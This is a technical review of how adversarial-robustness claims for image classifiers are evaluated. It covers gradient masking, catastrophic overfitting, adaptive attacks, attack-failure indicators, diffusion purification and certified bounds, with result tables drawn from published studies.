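Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. The papers all claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, so the researchers had to recover a usable gradient before attacking them. Where a defence contained a step with no useful gradient, they ran that step normally but used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. Where a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a defence ran a long optimisation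 loop on the input, they rewrote the problem so that the attack did not have to differentiate through the loop.

The table lists the cases where they report both the original accuracy and the accuracy under their own attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Defence | Dataset | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which recodes pixel values as strings of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
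| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as compression | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

They also reduced accuracy to 0% for a defence that randomly switches off neurons, which its developers had tested only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Accuracy fell to 5% for a method that detects adversarial examples. Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with a similar one from a generative model, was the most resistant of the seven and kept 55% accuracy. The attacks did not refute the claims of the other two defences, both of which used adversarial training.

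The developers' own results already showed one of the warning signs. The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding scored 80% under their white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it using a usable gradient, it scored lower than a model with adversarial training alone, so the encoding had made the result worse.

Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because the signs, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, may not cover every case of masking.

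### Twenty-five networks under the same attacks

Gomes compared 25 CIFAR-10 networks: three undefended, eleven with simple defences and eleven from published papers. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 25 steps, AutoAttack and SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's scores at random nearby points. Gomes does not state how many pictures each attack used, but all the accuracies are multiples of 0.5 points, and those under SPSA are whole numbers, which suggests 200 pictures for most attacks and 100 for SPSA.

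These are some of the results at a budget of 8/255. "Step-ll" training uses a single step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-trained, 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| PGD-trained, 16/255 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 33.0% |
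| FGSM-trained, 8/255 | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| FGSM-trained, 8/255, overfitted | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-trained, 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-ll-trained, 16/255 | 70.5% | 57.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Gradient clipping in training | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Strongest published defence | 88.0% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% |
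| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The overfitted network has 73% accuracy under FGSM but no robustness under PGD or AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network has 35% accuracy under FGSM, 29.5% under PGD and 27.5% under AutoAttack. Someone who tested only with FGSM would therefore choose the overfitted network. FGSM attacks even raise the accuracy of the network trained with FGSM at 16/255, from 71% on unaltered pictures to 77% after an attack at 8/255 and 88.5% after one at 16/255.

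Gomes also proposes treating a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks as a sign of masking. This check works well on the defended networks. The six that Gomes identified as masked lost between 32.5 and 77 points from FGSM to AutoAttack, while the other sixteen lost between 6 and 12.5. The check also flags the overfitted network, which passes the older checks because PGD beats FGSM and SPSA, larger budgets break more pictures, and unlimited PGD breaks them all.

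But the undefended ResNet-18 lost 43 points, more than two of the masked defences did, and Gomes does not count it as masked. PGD found an error on every picture by following that network's gradients, so the gradients do lead to adversarial examples, though not always in a single step. A large drop from FGSM to PGD therefore proves that a model is vulnerable, but not that a defence is hiding the vulnerability. Gomes seems to have had doubts too, since a drafting note left in the preprint expresses uncertainty about the argument that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when the attack gets stronger.

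The same ambiguity affects one of the two measures of masking that Gomes recommends, the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD choose. A value of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. At 8/255, the similarity is 0.72 for the PGD-trained network and 0.07 for the overfitted one, but it is only 0.06 for the undefended ResNet-18.

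Adversarial Interpolation, a published training method, is a harder case because its results look consistent. FGSM, PGD and SPSA left accuracy at 76%, 73.5% and 73%, but AutoAttack cut it to 39%. SPSA doesn't use the model's gradients, but it climbs a gradient estimated from nearby scores, so a misleading loss surface can make it fail too. Two of the standard checks did reveal the problem. When the budget doubled to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell only to 70%, while the PGD-trained network went from 29.5% to 8%. With no limit on the changes, PGD still failed on 4% of the pictures.

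### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name catastrophic overfitting to the failure that produced Gomes's overfitted network. They wanted to train robust networks with FGSM because a PGD attack with several steps makes each round of training several times as expensive. FGSM training can go well for a while and then fail suddenly:

1. At first FGSM finds damaging changes. The network learns to classify the altered pictures correctly, and its accuracy under PGD rises too.
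2. The network then finds another way to lower its training loss. As *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains, it learns to defeat FGSM by masking its gradients, so the attack's single step leads to a harmless picture.
3. FGSM now supplies only harmless pictures, and training no longer corrects errors elsewhere in the permitted set.
4. Accuracy under FGSM jumps while accuracy under PGD collapses.

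In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a CIFAR-10 network reached the last stage around its thirteenth pass through the training data. Its FGSM accuracy rose on both the training and test pictures. Ordinary overfitting, where a network memorises its training pictures, would not have raised test accuracy, so the network had overfitted to the attack instead.

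Wong and colleagues showed how much the details of the FGSM step matter. They trained networks against perturbations of up to 8/255, tested them using PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unaltered picture, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
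| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal a collapse in PGD accuracy, since the two networks with 0% accuracy under PGD have clean accuracies of 85% and 86%. Early stopping works because the researchers measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images during training and could stop when it collapsed.

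Wong and colleagues think the training examples need to cover the whole threat model. When FGSM starts from the unaltered picture, it changes nearly every pixel value by exactly 8/255, so training includes almost no smaller changes. A random start adds smaller changes. A step of 16/255 removes them, because it pushes every value to the limit or past it from any starting point, and the attack then cuts the change back to 8/255.

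At least on a small scale, the successful networks were robust rather than just better at masking their gradients. Wong and colleagues calculated the exact robust accuracy of small networks trained on handwritten digits, at budgets low enough to make this feasible. FGSM training with a random start performed almost the same as PGD training. An older version of FGSM training with a more restricted random start gave an average robust accuracy of 34.58% on the digits over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so the same recipe could succeed or fail by chance.

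Andriushchenko and Flammarion addressed the misleading gradient in 2020 with GradAlign. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), this method trains the network so that the loss gradients at the clean and the altered picture are more alike. The more alike these gradients are, the better a single step approximates many small ones. A later method, N-FGSM, strengthens the perturbation and no longer cuts it back to the budget. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* says such methods reduce or eliminate the failure but do not adequately explain its mechanism.

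*SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training among its baselines to compare how well newer methods avoid catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, also from 2026, attributes this failure to a gradual drift in the network's weights that does not show up in the training loss.

### Occasional overestimation in TRADES

Training with a multi-step attack reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, minimises

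$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. The first term, cross-entropy, penalises wrong answers on clean pictures. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much an attack can change the model's probabilities, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

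Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Most of the resulting accuracies for one normal and one unstable run were:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | APGD-CE | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 21.67% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
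| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 19.20% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is more accurate than the regular one on clean pictures and under PGD, but only about half as accurate under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accounted for most of the difference. Li and colleagues used accuracy under 10-step PGD to choose which stage of training to keep. This common practice can favour a network because it has begun to mask its gradients.

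They repeated the training ten times for each of several settings and called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded that under Square Attack by at least 8 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the results were:

| $\beta$ | 128 pictures per batch | 256 per batch | 512 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

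The problem is therefore rare at some settings and certain or nearly certain at others. Lower learning rates also helped. At $\beta=3$ with 128 images per batch, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the number of affected runs from ten to zero.

Li and colleagues trace the failure to the second term of the loss. The attack increases the difference between the network's probabilities for the clean and altered pictures, and training on this term reduces it. Neither step uses the correct label. The network can lower this term by making the attack ineffective. In unstable runs, accuracy on altered training pictures sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, much as it did for the network that Gomes trained with FGSM at 16/255.

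They detect the change with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If $x^k$ is the picture after $k$ steps of the attack and $g$ is the gradient of the loss there, then for L-infinity changes

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\langle x+\delta-x^k,\,g\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x,\,g\rangle.$$

FOSC measures how much more the attack could increase the loss if the loss were linear from $x^k$ onwards. It is zero when every pixel value has moved by the full budget in the gradient's direction. A sharp rise during training indicates that the attack has stopped converging. FOSC is also zero if the gradient vanishes, so a low value doesn't rule out that form of masking.

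Some runs recovered without intervention. In one, FOSC fell almost to zero as clean training accuracy dipped slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch had caused a large update that moved the network out of the troublesome region. They recommend producing a similar effect deliberately by adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) adds a check, also called FOSC, to an automated testing tool that reportedly detects 92% of masking cases. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from 12 known cases, and Talluri chose the threshold to reach at least 92% on them. The tool also defines FOSC differently, as the average size of the loss gradient. Large gradients occur in ordinary undefended networks, and vanishing gradients, which can also mask errors, would produce a low value. One of the two models the tool flagged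 on the RobustBench leaderboard is the fast FGSM-trained network of Wong and colleagues. In Gomes's tests, that network scored 55% under FGSM, 49.5% under PGD and 42.5% under AutoAttack, with no clear sign of masking.

### Drops with other causes

The first attack may simply have been badly configured. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per picture. Their optimality score compares the curve of accuracy against budget for one attack with the curve for the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each picture:

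$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}.$$

Here $\rho$ is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which accuracy falls to zero in the best results, $A$ is the area under the attack's own curve, and $A^*$ is the area under the best curve. If $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9, $A$ is 4.5 and $A^*$ is 3, the attack's score is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%.

On L1 changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The ART version used five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it had tried the smaller budgets. On L-infinity changes to ImageNet pictures, the original code scored only 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that AdvLib used the DLR loss by default and the original code used cross-entropy. If two papers had used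 different libraries, differences this large could easily be mistaken for a difference between defences.

To separate a faulty attack from masking, a tester can run the same code with the same settings on an undefended network and on a robust one that others have tested thoroughly. If the attack does badly there too, the attack is faulty. The Foolbox library's implementation of the BB attack broke only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures even with unlimited L-infinity changes, while a PGD implementation broke 100% on the same set of models. If an attack fails only on the new model, the tester can add steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling, then try a black-box attack. A black-box attack that succeeds where the white-box attack has levelled off points to masking.

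A larger budget also lowers accuracy, as expected. The accuracy of Gomes's PGD-trained network fell from 29.5% to 8% because the budget doubled, and its gradients were useful at both sizes. Only a comparison at the same budget and in the same norm can show that one attack missed adversarial examples that another found. When accuracy is plotted against budget for each attack, useful gradients normally give a curve that falls steadily to zero, while masking can produce a long flat stretch or a curve that never reaches zero.

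Small samples can also create differences between attacks. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pictures is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 3.5 points for an accuracy of 50% on 200 pictures and 0.5 points on 10,000. Gomes's network trained with PGD at 16/255 scored 38% under PGD, a white-box attack, and 36% under SPSA, a black-box one. With 200 pictures for PGD and 100 for SPSA, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points if the samples were independent, so the 2-point gap is little evidence that SPSA is the stronger attack. The 34-point gap between SPSA and AutoAttack on Adversarial Interpolation is far too large to attribute to chance.

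The remedy is to run both attacks on the same pictures and list those that only one attack causes the model to misclassify. If SPSA succeeds on a picture where PGD did not, PGD failed to find an error. The sample size matters only for estimating how often this happens.

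## When attacks agree and are all wrong

When one attack measures much lower accuracy than another, the gap at least shows that the weaker attack missed errors. If every attack misses the same errors, the accuracies agree and all of them are too high. Premise 2 of the argument from consistency, that steady measurements are close to true robust accuracy, is then false, and the table of results may not reveal this. Gomes's Adversarial Interpolation network was nearly such a case. Three attacks put its accuracy between 73% and 76% before AutoAttack lowered the figure to 39%.

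### What different attacks have in common

FGSM, PGD, CW, APGD and FAB all follow the model's gradients, so they depend on those gradients leading to errors. Score-based attacks avoid gradients but compare the model's scores on different inputs, which works well only if the model always gives the same scores for the same input. Attacks that estimate a gradient from the scores, such as SPSA, also need a fairly smooth loss around the picture. A transfer attack needs a substitute model that makes mistakes similar to the target's.

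Testing with several similar attacks can therefore reveal little more than testing with one. The original evaluation of Ensemble Diversity, a defence that trains several networks to differ from each other, used PGD and two closely related attacks, among others. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that if one of these three fails, the others probably will too. The original evaluation also ran all three for only ten steps. Taking more and larger steps cut accuracy from 48% to 10%, and adding repeated runs and an attack that searches differently cut it to 0%.

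Attacks can also fail together because they share an arithmetic or software problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that gradients rounded to zero in overconfident networks trained on voting data. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last picture, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

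### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that a defence is weak, and that each of four attacks has a 30% chance of missing the weakness so badly that measured accuracy stays high. The chance that all four miss depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. The last two columns of the table use Bayes' rule to give the probability that a defence is weak when measured accuracy is high under all four attacks, assuming that a robust defence always gets this result.

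| How the attacks fail | All four miss a weak defence | Defence is weak, if half of all defences are | Defence is weak, if 90% of all defences are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.3⁴ = 0.8% | 0.8% | 7% |
| Three together, the fourth independently | 0.3² = 9% | 8% | 45% |
| All together | 30% | 23% | 73% |

In the second row, the four attacks provide exactly as much evidence as two independent attacks would. In the third row, they provide only as much evidence as one, and more attacks with the same weakness would add none.

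Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one shared cause makes all four attacks miss 10% of the time, and otherwise they miss independently, often enough that each misses 30% of the time overall. All four then miss together 10.2% of the time. Variety in the attacks' assumptions matters more than the number of attacks. Adding more attacks of this kind can never bring the figure below 10%, but adding a single attack that doesn't depend on the shared cause, and misses 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, brings it down to about 3%.

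### Thirteen defences and their adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence it tests, so its designer can look for the assumption that the defence breaks. Tramèr and colleagues built such attacks for thirteen defences from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and substantially weakened the claims for all of them. The table lists the eight defences for which they report accuracies before and after the adaptive attack. Unless stated otherwise, the pictures are from CIFAR-10 and the budget is about 8/255.

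| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes, which combine many two-way classifiers | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity, budget 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR, a vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% (budget 0.031) |
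| A replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Mixup Inference, which blends the input with other pictures | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detector added to a classifier | 30% | 11% |
| The same, detectors used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

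The other five need different measures. One detector of adversarial examples had a claimed detection rate of 71.4% but caught none of the new attacks. A second detector also caught none, and the classifier it protected fell to 0% accuracy. A generative classifier failed on every CIFAR-10 picture. A defence for handwritten digits had a claimed accuracy of over 75% when an attacker could alter 55 pixels, but it typically failed after about 15, the same as an undefended model. The last defence, for speech recognition, raised the median size of a successful change only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

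Tramèr and colleagues report that nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but had often reused one that broke an earlier defence. Some attacks ran too briefly. Others maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the model closer to an error. Attacks on randomised defences often did not account for the randomness. ME-Net, for example, had resisted both a score-based and a decision-based attack, but Tramèr and colleagues note that both do poorly against randomised defences. Its adversarially trained version was weaker than adversarial training alone, which kept over 40% accuracy on the same network design.

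The failure of all thirteen defences isn't an estimate of how often defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, although they did so before they knew the results. The new figures are upper bounds too. Tramèr and colleagues had some reason to think that the 11% and 37% were nearly tight, because more steps and random starts lowered them by only about one percentage point.

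"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that no automated tool can replace tailoring attacks to each defence by hand. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the defences the paper covers, and on two of them AutoAttack succeeded only partially, while the paper's adaptive attacks succeeded completely.

### A model that defeats each kind of attack separately

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show how gradient-based and score-based attacks can fail on one model for different reasons. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the denoising network, very gently, for at most one pass through the data. Nothing in it obviously blocks gradients. They also built randomised ensembles, which draw on three models at random for each prediction.

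These are their CIFAR-10 accuracies for one network design, on 500 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The adaptive attack exploits the front end's small effect on the image.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with gradients estimated from scores | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| Single network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
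| Randomised ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Randomised ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end defeats PGD, which relies on gradients. Randomness defeats the two attacks that compare scores, probably because a score can change by chance. At least one standard attack still works when only one of these obstacles is present, but when both are, the three standard attacks leave 64% to 89% accuracy on a model that has almost no robustness.

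The agreement was even closer for classifiers adversarially trained at a small budget. The randomised ensemble had 94.4% clean accuracy, and AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack together lowered it only to 90.8%. Adversarial examples built without the front end lowered it to 18.2%. With 500 pictures, the margins of error are under four points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The models did fail one of the usual checks for masking, because their accuracy stayed above zero even when every pixel could take any value.

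AutoAttack can work against some randomised ensembles. When Boytsov and colleagues combined adversarially trained networks of three different designs, without front ends, the ensemble's accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly lower than the separate networks' accuracy under PGD.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) relies on the inference these ensembles undermine. Gradient-free attacks on its malware detector succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time, about as often as gradient attacks or less often, and the paper concludes that this consistency "indicates genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". The consistency makes a fault in the gradients alone less likely, but the defence rounds its inputs, and rounding can hide the effect of small changes from both gradient-based and score-based attacks. The paper's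 adaptive attack, which had only moderate success, is better evidence if its design accounted for the rounding.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed this defence in 2024. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, classifies them using several layers of one network, and combines the answers with a special voting rule. They claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the released code and tested 100 pictures from each collection at 8/255.

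| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Best adaptive results combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The randomness and the voting rule had masked the gradients. A test by Zimmermann and colleagues would have revealed this. It rebuilds the network's last layer so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, then runs the attack being tested. The original attack found an adversarial example for only 60% of the pictures.

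The claim had also looked plausible because when an attacker started from a blank picture and aimed for "cat", with no limit on the changes, the result had cat-like features. Earlier robust models had shown the same property, and it suggested that the gradients were useful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such interpretable gradients, which ME-Net had also shown, often accompany robustness but don't establish it.

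The first version of the re-evaluation also had an error, a bug that allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size. Fort discovered it, and the table shows the corrected figures. Such errors are easier to catch than missed adversarial examples, because anyone with the altered picture can measure the change and run the model on it. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program.

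### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step. A defence can use one to purify an input by adding enough noise to mask the attacker's change and then removing the noise. The cleaned picture then goes to an ordinary classifier. Computing the exact gradient through all these steps takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations used approximations.

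In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients through the purification process, or a shortened version of it, and averaged them over the process's randomness. The earlier approximation in this table treats purification as if it hardly changed the image. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy with the earlier approximation | Lowest accuracy found by Lee and Kim |
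|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, which purifies without a diffusion model | 47.18% | 0.00% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the approximation works badly here because diffusion models substantially change even clean inputs, whereas blurring and JPEG compression barely change them.

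The DiffPure paper used a better method, which recovers the gradient with a numerical equation solver. Lee and Kim measured 74.38% robust accuracy with that method, still over 27 points too high. AutoAttack, the standard suite, gave 63.60% even with Lee and Kim's gradients, so it was weaker here than plain PGD with averaging.

The original DiffPure paper, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), reports higher accuracy under Square Attack than under AutoAttack and infers that DiffPure is insensitive to gradient masking. This comparison would be good evidence for a deterministic model, but DiffPure adds fresh random noise to every input, which makes score-based attacks such as Square Attack less effective.

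Later work supports the lower figures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-evaluation that put DiffPure at 45.83%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients and found DiffPure and GDMP less robust than their developers had claimed. Kassis and colleagues, as summarised by Talluri, also object that evaluations often purify each picture only once. A picture classified correctly after one random run may be misclassified after the next, and an attacker may be able to try again.

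Kassis and colleagues also built an attack called DiffBreak. *TARO* (2026), a paper proposing a rival defence, reports that DiffBreak reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on 64 pictures, averaged over three trials. DiffBreak makes smooth changes and limits them by perceptual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel, so this result doesn't show that 46.84% is too high for changes of 8/255.

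Purification by image compression has produced a similar case. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a compression model called Hyperprior. Accuracy was 78.73% on unaltered pictures, 78.84% under white-box PGD and 78.82% under another attack, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 0.98%. The first two attacks agreed because neither did any damage. Black-box PGD had reduced accuracy to 48.76%, which was already a reason to doubt the first two results. Two other compression models, which produce more realistic pictures, lost little accuracy under the same adaptive attack.

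Privacy researchers have made the same mistake. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct training pictures from a finished model, and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that simple adaptive changes to these attacks recover substantially more from models whose developers had tested them only with fixed attacks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) is more careful about its limits. It gives accuracy under adaptive attack separately from accuracy under weaker attacks and calls the adaptive figure an upper bound.

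### Indicators of attack failure

Adaptive attacks require skill, and when one fails, the result looks much like robustness. Pintor and colleagues therefore examine the attack's progress as well as its result. They define six indicators, one for each way a gradient attack can fail.

| Failure | What triggers the indicator |
|---|---|
| There is no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation returns an error |
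| The gradient is too noisy | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average |
| The software discards a success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a picture that the model gets right |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| The attack does not fit the defence | The altered picture fools a stand-in model but not the defended one |
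| The attack is stuck | It fails even with unlimited changes |

The fourth indicator uses the best loss found so far, $\hat L^{(i)}$, after each step $i$. With $n$ steps in total, it computes

$$D=\frac{|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

and warns if $D$ is at least 0.01, because an attack that is still improving might succeed if it continued.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences. Other researchers had already shown that the evaluations of six were wrong. The seventh, a detector of adversarial examples, was included to test the indicators on that kind of defence. At least one indicator triggered for each defence, and fixing the problems lowered measured accuracy, which had ranged from 32% to 95%, to 9% or less. No indicator triggered for PGD on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy.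 These tests show that the indicators detect known kinds of failure, but they can't show how often the indicators miss an unfamiliar one. Pintor and colleagues warn that robustness isn't proven when no indicator triggers, and compare their method to software testing, which finds bugs without proving that none remain.

Pintor and colleagues ran both APGD attacks on six further published models and called all six evaluations unreliable, because for each model the attacks failed on some of ten pictures even with unlimited changes. But an attack can get stuck far from the original picture and still search effectively within 8/255, so these failures alone don't show that the accuracies at that limit are too high.

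### Certified bounds

Attacks limit true robust accuracy only from above. Certification limits it from below, by proving for individual pictures that no permitted change causes an error. If $R_{\text{cert}}$ is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly with such a proof, then

$$R_{\text{cert}}\ \le\ R\ \le\ W,$$

where $R$ is true robust accuracy and $W$ is the worst-case accuracy over the attacks. Suppose that $R_{\text{cert}}$ is 40% and $W$ is 46%. Only 6% of the pictures are in doubt, and no future attack within the threat model can push accuracy below 40%, whatever assumptions the earlier attacks shared. If $R_{\text{cert}}$ is 5%, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 46%.

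The earlier two-pixel model, with a smaller $v^3$ term, shows how such a proof works and why it can fall short. With $u$ and $v$ still between −1 and 1, its margin is now

$$m(u,v)=1-0.5u-0.2v+0.6v^3.$$

The model is correct as long as the margin is positive. A simple certificate adds up the lowest possible value of each term, 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.3, which doesn't prove the model robust. But the model is robust, with a lowest margin of 0.1, at $u=1$ and $v=-1$. The sum is too low because it lets $v$ be 1 in one term and −1 in another. If the changes can't exceed 0.8, the same calculation gives about 0.13, which proves the model robust to those changes. In a deep network, this underestimation can build up from layer to layer.

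Zhang and colleagues distinguish two approaches. One trains the network to improve a lower bound that is easy enough to calculate. The other, randomised smoothing, trains on noisy pictures and combines many noisy predictions, for example 1,000, for each input. Each answer therefore takes far more computation, and the guarantee is only probabilistic. If each certificate had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, ten in 10,000 would be wrong on average. The guarantee also applies only to the combined classifier, not to the network's single predictions.

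Boytsov and colleagues say provable defences have limited applicability. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and robustness against the attacks that deployed systems face. A valid proof also rules out successful attacks only within the set of changes it names. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions an attack that Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified defences, and such an attack can succeed by using changes outside that set.

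## Whether robustness carries over to other perturbations and other data

Even an exact measurement of true robust accuracy covers only one threat model. Premise 3 of the argument from consistency, that robustness under the tested threat models carries over to untested ones, needs separate evidence. The premise can be false even for a model with perfectly usable gradients and no errors that an attack could miss.

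### Two linear classifiers

Take a classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by a weight, adds a constant, and answers "ship" if the total score $s$ is positive. The most damaging L-infinity change of size $\varepsilon$, which FGSM finds on a linear model, lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker with an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$ does best by moving in proportion to the weights, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the straight-line length of the weight vector. A correctly classified ship therefore lies at these distances from the decision boundary:

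$$d_\infty=\frac{s}{\|w\|_1},\qquad d_2=\frac{s}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The table shows the formulas' results for two invented classifiers. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the budgets are the usual 8/255 (about 0.031) for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2.

| Weights | Score | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | Robust at L-infinity 8/255 | Robust at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 equal to 1 | 50 | 0.016 | 0.90 | No | Yes |
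| One equal to 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | No |

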